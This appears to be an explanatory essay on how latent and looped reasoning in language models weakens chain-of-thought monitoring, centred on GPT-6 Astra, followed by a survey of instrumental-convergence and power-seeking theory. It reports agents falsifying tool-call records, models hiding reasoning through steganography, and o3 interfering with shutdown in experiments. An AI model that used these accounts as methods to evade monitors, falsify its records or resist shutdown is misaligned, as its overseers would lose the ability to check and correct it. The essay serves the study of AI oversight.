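
A cut-off between the two is hard to justify. Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, has proposed that a model no longer relies primarily on text once it can run more than 100,000 serial operations without passing through words. By his estimate, one pass of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, involves about 400, so the model could loop 250 times before it exceeded that threshold. Roger's way of counting is a third one, and his numbers do not match those of either paper. He proposed the threshold to define a term for use in forecasts, and it would be far too high as a safety limit if Irving's specialists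 are correct.

A model may also need less hidden reasoning to evade a monitor than the original argument assumed. The essay on Astra draws this conclusion from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. The agents tried to tamper with the records of their own actions, and some faked the results of tool calls. An agent that can do this needs only enough hidden reasoning to think of a way to falsify its record, not to devise a complete plan in one pass. It can then do the rest of its thinking unmonitored.

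### When the text itself becomes unreadable

A monitor can learn little from a model's text if the text makes no sense, even if the model has very low depth. Korbak and colleagues list several ways this could happen without a change of architecture. The most direct is reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers, which does nothing to keep the model's reasoning legible. Earlier research found that language models trained on such rewards can drift away from readable English. Pressure on the style or length of the reasoning can also make it a less accurate record of how the model reached its answer.

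A model could also hide secret content in innocent-looking text, which is called steganography. Brown-Cohen and his colleagues cite proofs that a Transformer can do this undetectably, and they expect that deliberate fine-tuning could eventually teach a model to do it. In stress tests where models needed a chain of thought to do well, models without such training struggled to hide the relevant reasoning from a monitor.

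Sheffield and colleagues deliberately define depth without regard to whether the chain of thought is legible. If training garbles a chain of thought, the depth figure stays the same, because it depends only on what was known beforehand. They considered requiring the text to remain legible, but worried that developers would meet the requirement by training the chain of thought to look like clean English, which could make it easy to read but misleading. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, puts the depth of the company's GPT-6 Astra within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but has said that chain-of-thought monitoring is getting worse for reasons that do not depend on architecture.

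Researchers can check for this kind of decay by rewording a model's reasoning while keeping its ordinary meaning, then seeing whether the model still reaches its answers. If it does much worse, it may have been relying on something in the wording that people do not see. Sheffield and colleagues collect mixed evidence. In one study, rewording reduced performance moderately, partly because it removed words that express doubt. In a different version of the test, described in its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic fine-tuned a base model on either the original reasoning or a paraphrase, and the two led to similar performance.

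## Whether developers would adopt latent reasoning

Those who expect developers to adopt latent reasoning argue that if a model that reasons in its vectors performs better for the same cost, companies competing for customers will switch to it, and the loss of a safety method will not hold them back for long. Skeptics doubt that latent reasoning would give a better model for the money, but they rarely dispute this account of how companies behave.

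*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a 2025 essay from the research group Aether, collects six arguments for a transition to neuralese (an informal name for latent reasoning) and seven against. Its author had spent a year asking people whether the leading companies would switch within a few years, but did not reach a confident opinion.

### What a model would gain

The best-known argument for switching to latent reasoning is that text loses information, because each pass reduces a whole vector to one token. The essay quotes a comparison from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, about as much as one 16-bit number, while the vector that produced it contains thousands of such numbers. A vector of 8,192 such numbers can hold 131,072 bits, nearly 8,000 times as much as the token.

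This comparison overstates the loss. Attention still lets later tokens draw on earlier vectors, so most of the information remains available at the same layer or higher. A model also may not need all that capacity. DiffusionGemma, for instance, did as well on benchmarks without most of the information in its vectors. A design with less constrained vectors might make more use of them, but a count of bits doesn't measure how large that benefit would be.

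Changes in how companies use their computing power also favour latent reasoning. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, and some recurrent designs are very inefficient at this because they must process the text in sequence. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for a whole answer, which it has to generate one token at a time anyway, so a strictly sequential design loses much less efficiency. *13 Arguments* estimates that companies until recently used about 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for later training, whereas xAI's Grok 4 announcement implied roughly equal amounts. If later training keeps growing, a company could pre-train an ordinary Transformer efficiently and then convert it to a recurrent one.

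The other four arguments for a transition are weaker. A model with unlimited hidden computation can do everything a model with a written chain of thought can, since it can still write, but this ignores the cost. The essay also offers the intuition that training would find better ways to chain reasoning steps in the weights than in a string of words. Some people, including Einstein, have reported thinking without words. Researchers had also published at least ten papers on recurrent language models within a year, a sign that the old technical problems might be solvable.

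### What it would cost

The main technical objection is the loss of parallel training. A Transformer can process all the tokens of a 1,000-token passage at once during pre-training because the text already exists. If each token's calculation needs the finished vector from the token before, the model has to process the tokens one at a time, which leaves most of the hardware idle. Researchers can reduce the slowdown by training on short chains of recurrence and hoping that the model generalizes to longer ones, but by late 2025 this had not worked at large scale.

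This objection mostly doesn't apply to looped Transformers. In the usual design, a looped Transformer passes nothing between tokens beyond what ordinary attention passes, so it can still process the whole passage at once. But looping makes the model deeper, so each batch of training data takes longer. Companies rarely let a training run exceed six months, since they want to use the latest hardware and methods. If each batch takes four times as long, a run of the same length covers a quarter as many batches. A company can compensate with bigger batches, but beyond a certain size this helps very little.

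Language may also be a good medium for a model to think in. Nearly all training text spells out its reasoning in words, and no comparable collection of vectors exists for a model to learn from. A useful model also has to write essays and code anyway. Leaving words out of its reasoning gains little if its internal concepts are close to human ones, and requires extra translation if they are far from them. The essay suggests that people may rely on words partly because distinct units are easier to correct than continuous thoughts. Researchers have also known for about thirty years that recurrence makes training unstable, so they would probably have found an easy remedy by now if one existed.

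The two remaining objections concern the value of readable reasoning. Customers use a visible chain of thought to find out why a model ignored an instruction, and developers use it to build misuse detectors and train later models. But OpenAI has hidden most of this text from users since its first reasoning model, o1. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explains that the company did this mainly to avoid pressure to make the text look acceptable, and secondarily to stop rivals from training on it. OpenAI evidently thought it could keep its customers without showing them everything, so the business value lies mostly in what its own staff can do with the text.

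*13 Arguments* expresses doubt that companies would give up a much more capable design for long for the sake of safety, but finds some hope in the joint paper by Korbak and colleagues, which Pachocki co-authored. The industry went a little further in January 2026, when the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI helped found, published its *Issue Brief*. The brief recommends that, all else equal, developers prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning until other interpretability methods give similar insight. It suggests that a developer might turn down a slight gain in capability that made the chain of thought much less legible. However, it allows other considerations to override its recommendations and sets no limit on how much reasoning a model may do without writing it out.

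### Forecasts with a threshold

Forecasters have tried to define "adoption" in a way they can check. Fabien Roger's limit of 100,000 serial operations comes from a forecasting question on whether early transformative AI will primarily use text. Only "heavy" operations, such as matrix multiplications, count towards the limit, and the model must also take at least a million serial operations to produce an answer. The text need not accurately describe the model's reasoning. When *13 Arguments* appeared, the prediction market on the question put the chance of text at 47 per cent.

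The essay's author thought the limit far too generous and lowered it to 10,000 operations. Qwen3-235B, to the author's knowledge the deepest open Transformer released in 2025, has 94 layers with about five heavy operations each, so one pass takes about 470. It would need 22 passes between words to exceed 10,000 operations, and 213 to exceed 100,000.

Leo Gao set up another market on whether Transformer-based architectures would still be the best for language modelling by 2026, and it stood at 91 per cent. This is a different question from Roger's, because a looped Transformer that repeated its stack 300 times would count as a success for the Transformer in Gao's market but as a departure from text in Roger's.

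### From Coconut to two-loop models

Researchers built two families of latent reasoning models. Coconut (2024) belongs to the family that passes a vector from step to step. It kept parallel pre-training by fine-tuning a conventional Transformer. Its benchmark results were unimpressive, and by late 2025 nobody had scaled the method up to a large model.

The other family is looped Transformers, which date back to the Universal Transformer of 2018. In a September 2026 review of these designs, AI researcher Sebastian Raschka describes Huginn, a 2025 model that repeats four shared blocks of layers between two initial blocks and two final ones. The number of loops varies at random during training so that whoever runs the model can choose it later. With 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 blocks, and with 64 loops, it passes through 260. Performance on HellaSwag, a test of common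 sense, mostly stopped improving after about eight loops, while mathematics and coding benefited from more.

| Model | Size (parameters) | What repeats | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn (2025) | 3.5 billion | Four middle blocks | 32 on average in training, up to 64 in use |
| Ouro-Thinking (2025) | 2.6 billion | All 48 blocks | 4 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B (July 2026) | 3 billion | All 22 blocks | 2 |
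| Loopie (July 2026) | 20 billion, about 2 billion active | Shared blocks | 2 |
| SMELT (September 2026) | Up to 54 billion, excluding embeddings | The middle half of the blocks | 2 |

Most of these figures are Raschka's. The figures for Loopie and the average for Huginn come from a literature summary in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* An AI model wrote that summary for the author, who had not read most of the papers.

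The larger models in the table loop less. The Nanbeige team found that a third pass improved the model slightly, but not enough to justify the extra computation. A second pass through the same blocks takes about as much computation as a pass through new ones, and mainly saves the memory needed to store more weights. The SMELT researchers compared looped and ordinary models with roughly equal computation per token, parameter counts and stored attention data. They estimated that looped models need between 6.8 and 18 per cent less training computation to predict text equally well. That saving is enough to interest a company that spends billions on training, but it supports looping twice rather than a thousand times.

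The full-bandwidth Transformer, from August 2026, returned to the first family. At each step it mixes the previous token's final vector with the newly chosen token, so information that people can't read can pass from step to step through the entire text. A base model with a billion parameters wrote shorter reasoning on a set of mathematics problems, with no loss of accuracy. The shortening disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions, and they did not test whether adding layers alone would also have shortened the reasoning.

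### The reports about Astra

At the start of September 2026, about two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology news site The Information reported that the model had a looped architecture (*OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, 2026). The approach reportedly resembled Huginn's, and OpenAI reportedly limited its use to keep the chain of thought legible.

Safety researchers reacted within hours. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Tech Brew quoted Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research as warning that the shift could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called it potentially reckless. He told Jeremy Kahn, in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could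 make future …* (2026), that investigators had relied on written chains of thought to work out how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July.

Some press coverage made the change sound larger than it was. Kahn wrote that a looped Transformer produces no text except its final answer and can match a standard model with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. Raschka points out that such a model can still write a chain of thought and only does more computation before each token. The SMELT team's matched comparison suggests a much smaller saving in computing power.

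Pachocki replied on the social network X that the reporting was confused and that he did not want it to start "a race into unmonitorability". In the same reply, he put Astra's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's and blamed the decline in monitoring on something other than architecture. *How concerned should we be* guesses from his figure that Astra uses three or four loops. Raschka thought it highly likely that the model is looped, but noted that OpenAI had not confirmed this and that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

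Greenblatt observed that the statement was consistent with a "dial", currently set low, that OpenAI could turn up with little or no further training. Huginn shows that this is possible in principle, because its developers seldom trained it with 64 loops but could run it with that many. Adding real layers, by contrast, would mean training a new model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, was more worried that competitors might go further even if OpenAI did not. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with proper technical specifications.

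OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and its own evaluations confirmed that the model was harder to monitor. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model judged what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. This monitor did worse with Astra than with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most reasoning lengths when it saw only the chain of thought. It also generally did worse when it saw both the chain of thought and the actions, but it did better when it saw only the actions. On 6 September, in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki called OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring "progressively diminishing".

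### Why Astra became harder to monitor

Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. According to OpenAI, its chains of thought were shorter, more often empty or nearly empty, and more likely to leave out the evidence a monitor needs. In several tests the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length, but in two it did not. In one of those two, which involved questions about health, something in the prompt had shifted Astra's answer, but the chain of thought gave a reason that sounded independent of that influence.

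Astra could write less because it could do more without writing. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra's time horizon for mathematics without a chain of thought at 30.9 minutes, against 3.6 minutes for Sol, although it warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. The increase from one model to the next was 8.6-fold, which would take more than two years at the pace Redwood Research found among Anthropic's models.

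An informal test suggests the same. A member of an online forum gave OpenAI models long chains of arithmetic, in which each step changed one of a few variables, and allowed them to output only the final number. Astra managed chains about four times as long as Sol could. Astra could guess some answers with statistical shortcuts, but it still led the other models by a factor of about three after the forum member changed the tasks to prevent this. One person devised and ran the test, and nobody has reviewed it.

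Greater depth would explain these results, and Pachocki's statement does not rule it out, because he compared Astra with GPT-4, not with Sol. If both current models are within a factor of two of GPT-4, one could be half as deep as GPT-4 and the other twice as deep, a fourfold difference. Small changes in depth may also have large effects. *How concerned should we be* cites experiments on open models in which a 1.3-fold increase in layers accompanied a doubling of the horizon without a chain of thought. At that rate, doubling the layers would multiply the horizon by about six. It warns that other differences between the models confound this estimate, and that repeating layers probably helps less than adding new ones. Joey Yudelson's rough estimate is that depth matters much less for evading a monitor in one set of sabotage tests, where a model would need six to eight times as many layers to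 double its ability.

OpenAI's researchers explain the decline differently. Tomek Korbak attributed it to a jump in the models' intelligence and ruled out both changes of architecture and direct training pressure on the chain of thought. He had earlier listed a shift to latent reasoning among four threats to monitoring in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (2025). Pachocki likewise writes that better pre-training has made the models much smarter even when they write no reasoning. Raschka finds this plausible because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and so needs less text to recover from them. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, uses 80 per cent more tokens for similar results, and he doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable because it uses fewer.

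Ordinary progress seems too slow to account for all of it. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a critique published soon after the release, estimates that a model with Astra's general ability would be expected to have a horizon of five to nine minutes. It suggests that several things may have changed at once, including the looping and training data that now contains many descriptions of how AI companies monitor chains of thought.

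Training probably contributed as well. OpenAI measures how well a model can follow instructions about its own chain of thought, because a model that can control this text might mislead a monitor. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9 per cent of the time, Sol 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7 per cent. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and still answered correctly. Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, unlike that of earlier models. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly grade the chain of thought to any significant degree. But Pachocki describes how training could affect it indirectly, because models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages.

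In the system card, OpenAI is "quite confident" that the architecture did not cause this greater control. OpenAI does not say the same about Astra's ability to solve problems without writing, which it found to rise together with the control. Separating the explanations would require training two models that are identical except that one is looped, and only the developer can do that at Astra's scale. Pachocki promised further details of the architecture, but *An Alien Mind* contains none. Redwood Research has proposed that companies regularly publish externally verified information of this kind. On the evidence so far, better pre-training and reinforcement learning probably explain much of the decline, and extra depth could explain a substantial part of the rest.

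### Adoption by degrees

If Astra is looped, a leading developer has adopted a recurrent design, but this would not count as a change under the 2025 forecasts. Roger estimates that one pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 heavy operations. If GPT-4 is twice as deep as GPT-3, and Astra twice as deep as GPT-4, one pass of Astra takes about 1,600. That is about a sixth of the stricter limit of 10,000 and less than a fiftieth of Roger's own limit, so Astra would count as a model that relies on text. It would also count as a Transformer under Gao's question. Astra probably complies with the wording of the Frontier Model Forum's recommendation too, since a model of that depth still has to write in order to reason at length.

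Monitoring still became less reliable, and *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* reports that nobody had predicted a decline of that size. The arguments of 2025 mostly compared today's models with a fully recurrent successor that would reason in vectors for thousands of steps. Developers more likely had an incentive to make a smaller change. Using only two or a few recurrent passes saves some money, keeps training parallel and leaves most of the chain of thought in place, so a company can adopt them without deciding to give up readable reasoning. The same company or another can then add a few more passes to its next model for the same reasons.

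A threshold is still useful because it stops people from redefining adoption after the event. But the more hidden reasoning a model can do, the more likely it is to be hard to monitor, so multiplying a single probability of adoption by a single probability of harm discards most of the relevant information. Forecasting quantities by a given date would be more informative, such as how many passes the leading models make per token, or how long a problem they can solve without writing out any reasoning. For a looped model, the forecast should also specify whether the number of passes is the number the developer allows or the largest number at which the model still improves.

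## The argument that capable agents will seek power

The argument that capable agents will seek power is older than the case about latent reasoning. It is meant to apply to capable systems of any design, because it starts from what an agent has reason to do rather than how a network computes. Whatever an agent's goal is, the agent will usually be better able to achieve it if it keeps running and controls more resources. Agents with very different final goals would therefore pursue many of the same means, some of which would bring them into conflict with people. Researchers call this thesis instrumental convergence. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes Stuart Russell's short version: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead".

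### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" will have certain tendencies, which he called drives. He reasoned that a system with goals gains from understanding and improving its own operation. A system that improves itself will want to make its goals explicit as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and will come to choose much as a rational agent in economics does. Almost every such system, he argued, will then protect its utility function from modification and whatever it uses to measure success from corruption. It will also avoid harm to itself, acquire resources and try to use them efficiently.

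The argument's application to systems "of any design" depends on its middle step, in which systems that do not yet maximise a utility function come to do so. In the transcript of a talk with the same title, Omohundro (2009) predicted that nearly all sufficiently powerful systems would, through learning and self-improvement, "converge on a particular architecture". This is a forecast about which architecture systems will adopt for themselves, and it needs its own evidence. A system that never redesigns itself might keep a messier set of motives. Omohundro also allowed for exceptions by defining a drive as a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it.

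*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a very capable system need not have humane aims. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some means would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The usual examples are survival, keeping one's present goals, self-improvement, better technology and resources.

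### Agents that take over their own reward

Theorists first worked out some of these claims for mathematically defined agents modelled on Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the idealised reward-maximiser whose finite versions Muehlhauser and Hibbard used for exploratory engineering. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) gave such agents a "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. The paper compared four agents: one maximised a reward signal, one pursued a goal, one tried to predict its inputs and one sought knowledge.

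The reward-maximiser uses the delusion box because its task is to make the reward signal as high as possible, and the box does this without any work in the outside world. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls this a precise analogy to the 1954 experiment in which a rat pushed a bar to send current into the reward centre of its brain.

Ring and Orseau then allowed the environment to read and change the agent's code. Under reasonable conditions, the reward-maximiser now behaved exactly like an agent whose only task was to survive, meaning to keep its code intact. Once an agent can give itself the maximum reward at every step, a change to its code is almost the only thing that can still reduce its reward. An agent can therefore act to survive even if its objective does not include survival.

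Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaved entirely as expected. That exception matters for the claim about any design, because the four agents shared the same idealised machinery but had different goals. *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* reports further results of this kind. Daniel Dewey showed that an AIXI-like agent that depends on people for its rewards will seek to replace them with a mechanism that delivers rewards more reliably. He proposed "value learners" instead, which start out not knowing what they should want and learn it from evidence. Hibbard showed that an agent can avoid wireheading (seizing its own reward signal) if it has some foreknowledge of its environment and maximises a utility function that its designers define over its internal model of the world. In this setting, the hazard follows from the form of the objective, and designers can sometimes remove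 it by changing the objective.

### A theorem about most reward functions

These proofs cover a few objectives, whereas instrumental convergence is a claim about most objectives. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) defined "most" precisely and proved a version of the claim.

The formal version of the argument uses Markov decision processes, each of which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action. A reward function R assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible total reward. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts. At values close to 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present.

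Turner and his co-authors defined the power of a state s as the ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total discounted reward that the best policy would earn starting from s, and E is the average over a range of possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control where it starts, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

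Suppose an agent stands at a fork. Going left leads to one end state, where it stays forever. Going right leads to a junction where it can choose among three other end states. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and discounting is negligible, so only the reward at the end state matters. The four end states are equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4.

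The junction also has more power. The left end state's power is the average of one draw, or 1/2, while the junction's is the average of the highest of three draws, or 3/4. (This equals the probability that going right is optimal only because the draws are uniform.) With 99 end states on the right, going right would be optimal 99 times in 100. The result also depends on discounting. If γ were 0, the agent would compare only the left end state with the junction itself, and each direction would be optimal half the time.

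Turner and colleagues count permutations, so the result doesn't depend on drawing rewards independently, an assumption that someone who expected a large reward on the left would reject. Suppose the left end state has a reward of 10 and the three on the right have rewards of 5, 3 and 0. These four numbers can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, with the 10 on the left in 6 of them and on the right in 18. The largest reward is split the same way for any four different numbers, whatever anyone expected beforehand.

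The general theorem concerns two actions, a and b, that lead to separate parts of the environment. Suppose the futures available after a include a copy of all the futures available after b, with the states relabelled. Then for any reward function, at least as many of its permutations make a optimal as make b optimal. A similar result holds for power. For an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, it is enough to compare the states or cycles where it could end up.

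Modellers often represent shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent can never leave, and most environments have many other states where the agent could end up. So for most reward functions, in this sense of "most", a policy that maximises average reward avoids shutdown. The same corollary covers any other single state where the agent could remain. For example, a robot that maximises average reward will also tend not to stay forever on one particular spot in a room, although it can cross that spot and move on, which it cannot do with shutdown.

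The proof requires several conditions:

- The number of states is finite, and the agent can observe which state it is in.
- The agent follows an optimal policy.
- The environment has the required symmetry. Turner and colleagues call the symmetries for their general result hard to satisfy, although those for average reward are more common.
- "Most" means most permutations of a reward function, each counted once. A footnote concedes that people might be more likely to specify some of these than others.

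The results are also most informative about choices that an agent cannot undo. If two states can each be reached from the other in one step and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their power differs by at most 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01, so an agent that can go back in one step has given up almost no power.

Optimal agents also do not always go where power is greatest. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes a small environment in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the higher-power action is optimal only one time in three. The same figures arise in a example with a crossroads that has routes to three towns, a shortcut that leads straight to two of them, and rewards only in the towns. The crossroads offers more choice, but a traveller who wants to reach either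 of those two towns soon will take the shortcut.

### Beyond optimal agents

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the result does not require optimality, which matters because no trained system of any complexity is optimal. The paper considers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever a setting leads it to the first set, some rearrangement of that setting leads it to the second. If n different rearrangements do this, and they never produce the same setting twice, then at least n times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first.

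If a reward function sends the agent left at the fork, swapping the left end state's reward with that of any of the three states on the right sends the agent right instead. There are three such swaps, so n is 3, and the ratio of 3 to 1 follows without listing all 24 permutations.

A perfect maximiser passes this test, and so does a simple learning algorithm that tries actions and repeats the one that seems to give the most reward. A procedure that picks an end state at random also passes, since it goes right three times in four. Such a procedure does not want power, so "tends to seek power" here means only that more of the possible outcomes lie in one direction. The theorem does not apply to a procedure that goes left whatever its setting, because that procedure is not retargetable.

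Turner and Tadepalli illustrated the idea with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player explores a temple and collects items. DQN, a learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for items cannot make it leave. With an algorithm that can explore three more rooms, the trained agent may stay in the first room if a key there is worth more than a sword outside, but it leaves to get the sword if the two rewards are swapped. Turner and Tadepalli speculated from such cases that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and so more inclined to seek power.

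Turner and Tadepalli's paper also contains an example that makes prediction harder. Suppose an agent playing a game has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down. If changing the setting redirects the agent among outcomes, most settings will lead it to survive, because more outcomes are available to it alive than dead. If changing the setting redirects it among first moves, most settings will lead it to one of the other four moves, and it will die. The same theorem therefore supports opposite predictions, depending on what the setting controls. Turner and Tadepalli considered retargeting over moves less worrying but also less useful, and it is reasonable to expect developers to want the more useful kind. Which description fits a particular trained system remains an empirical question.

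### From theorem to forecast

Anyone using the theorems to forecast real AI has to show that trained systems resemble the agents in them. Turner himself has warned against one common way of making this link. In a footnote to the 2022 paper, he and Tadepalli say that they use "reward function" loosely, as if it described a trained agent's goals. They cite his essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which argues that reward changes a network during training but does not ensure that the network will pursue reward in new situations. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats this caution and adds that later theorists have extended the results to learned goals, but only by assuming that those goals are compatible with training. Extending the results beyond optimal agents therefore answers only part of the objection, because how close an agent is to optimal and whether it is trying to maximise reward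 are separate questions. The next case covers how a trained system comes to have goals at all.

Counting permutations is also a poor way to judge which goals are likely. Turner and his co-authors acknowledged in 2019 that developers try to specify a good reward function rather than choosing one blindly, although they thought it might still be hard to find one without a harmful incentive. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have become one. Adding more crimes to his options would increase the number of permutations that favour crime without making him more likely to commit one. He thinks the same applies to a capable AI whose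 values favour shutdown over harming people, provided it learns values reasonably well from reasonably good training.

The count also depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities. Thorstad proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. At the fork, if the left branch led to a choice of ten such states with independent rewards, going left would be optimal 10 times in 13. A defender of the theorem could accept this, but then the danger has an easy remedy. The defender could instead answer that a sensible agent would see little difference between one harmless state and ten. That is surely right about most goals anyone would care about, but it relies on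 a judgement about what the agent values, which counting permutations was supposed to make unnecessary.

Because of these objections, the theorem cannot be used to estimate how likely capable agents are to seek power. But the objections do not refute Omohundro's weaker opening claim, that a system with a harmless goal is not necessarily harmless. One plausible goal that makes survival useful is enough to show that a developer cannot assume a system is safe just because its goal does not mention power.

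### Keeping options open and taking over

An agent that reliably kept its options open might still do nothing more harmful than charge its battery. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad separates three claims that Bostrom's thesis tends to merge. The weakest is that some means would help with many goals. The second is that many intelligent agents would pursue those means. The third and strongest, which the argument for catastrophe needs, is that they would pursue them far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law.

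He adds that the theorems are about options and shutdown, and that the claim that agents will take resources from everyone else is a conjecture in the 2019 paper. Turner and colleagues likewise wrote that they did not yet formally understand whether or when power-seeking policies disempower other agents. Under their definition, an agent that wants to save the whales gains power by putting itself in a better position to save them.

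Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* finds that even if an agent's desires were random, instrumental rationality would favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires, and leave the agent with more choices later. The last of these partly confirms the theorems of Turner and colleagues, who also found a bias towards keeping options open. But Gallow does not find a comparable bias towards survival, self-enhancement, new technology or resources. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that wiping out human control might reduce an agent's options by leaving fewer others to deal with.

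One reader replied that Gallow's models contain no actions like those on Bostrom's list. Agents acquire resources to put themselves in a better position for later choices, so a model without such an action cannot show that agents would decline to take it. The reply has merit, because money and energy have no special role when desires are random over a bare list of outcomes. In the actual world, they can be exchanged for many other things, and the case for instrumental convergence has always relied on that fact.

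Philosophers also disagree about whether rational agents will want to keep their goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a third philosopher, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so is not failing to take the means to any goal it has. This shows at most that dropping a goal is not irrational. An agent that cares now about how the future turns out may still expect a worse result if its goals change, and may act to prevent the change.

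Some defenders of the thesis have responded to critics by making weaker claims. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) aims to state the "important kernel of truth" in the thesis and argues that power is a convergent goal under several definitions. It concedes that in many situations none of these definitions ranks the available options, so the thesis does not help predict what an agent will do. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* lists what a rational bid for control would require. The system must be able to plan in pursuit of goals, its goals must have the right structure, and its overall incentives must favour an attempt, which requires at least a realistic chance of success.

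Simple arithmetic shows how much the last condition matters. Suppose a system values complete control at 1 and a failed attempt at 0, and expects to get v by cooperating. It gains by trying to take over only if its chance of success exceeds v. If cooperation gives it nearly everything it wants, say v = 0.9, an 80 per cent chance is not enough, whereas a 20 per cent chance is enough if v is 0.1. Power is useful to the system in both cases, but the cases differ in how well it can do without power and in whether taking control would mean losing something else it values.

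The argument therefore still depends on how a system is designed. It supports the claim that power will usually be useful to an agent with open-ended aims, on any architecture capable of planning. But whether the agent pursues power depends on its other values, its alternatives and its chances of success, all of which vary from one system to another. Thorstad, in turn, assumes a good deal about those other values. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would infect all living people with tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. The answer is good evidence that a language model can understand the instruction as a person would, but much weaker evidence about what an agent will do in the middle of a task, when no one has asked it an ethical question.

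### What experiments on language models found

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) judged the empirical case for power-seeking weak and suggested that models might not yet be capable or goal-directed enough to show it. One researcher quoted in the review thought that sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with its users, could count as building influence over them, but considered it more likely that training had simply reinforced the habit.

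*The Alignment Problem* cites a 2023 experiment in which language models fine-tuned to maximise their reward in games took the most power-seeking actions. This result fits the instrumental explanation, because power presumably helped them score. But it also fits a simpler explanation, in which training rewarded certain moves and the models learned to repeat them, without any general understanding that power is useful.

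Experiments in 2025 tested self-preservation more directly. Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave models a series of simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next one. When given no instruction about how to respond, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the prompt told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. The task did not reward survival itself.

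Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a less alarming explanation, that the models had received conflicting instructions. The prompt contained instructions to finish the problems and to let the machine shut down, but didn't rank the two. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda rewrote it to state that shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. Palisade later tested more models and reported that several still interfered with shutdown in some runs despite explicit instructions not to, and that the rates varied greatly with the wording.

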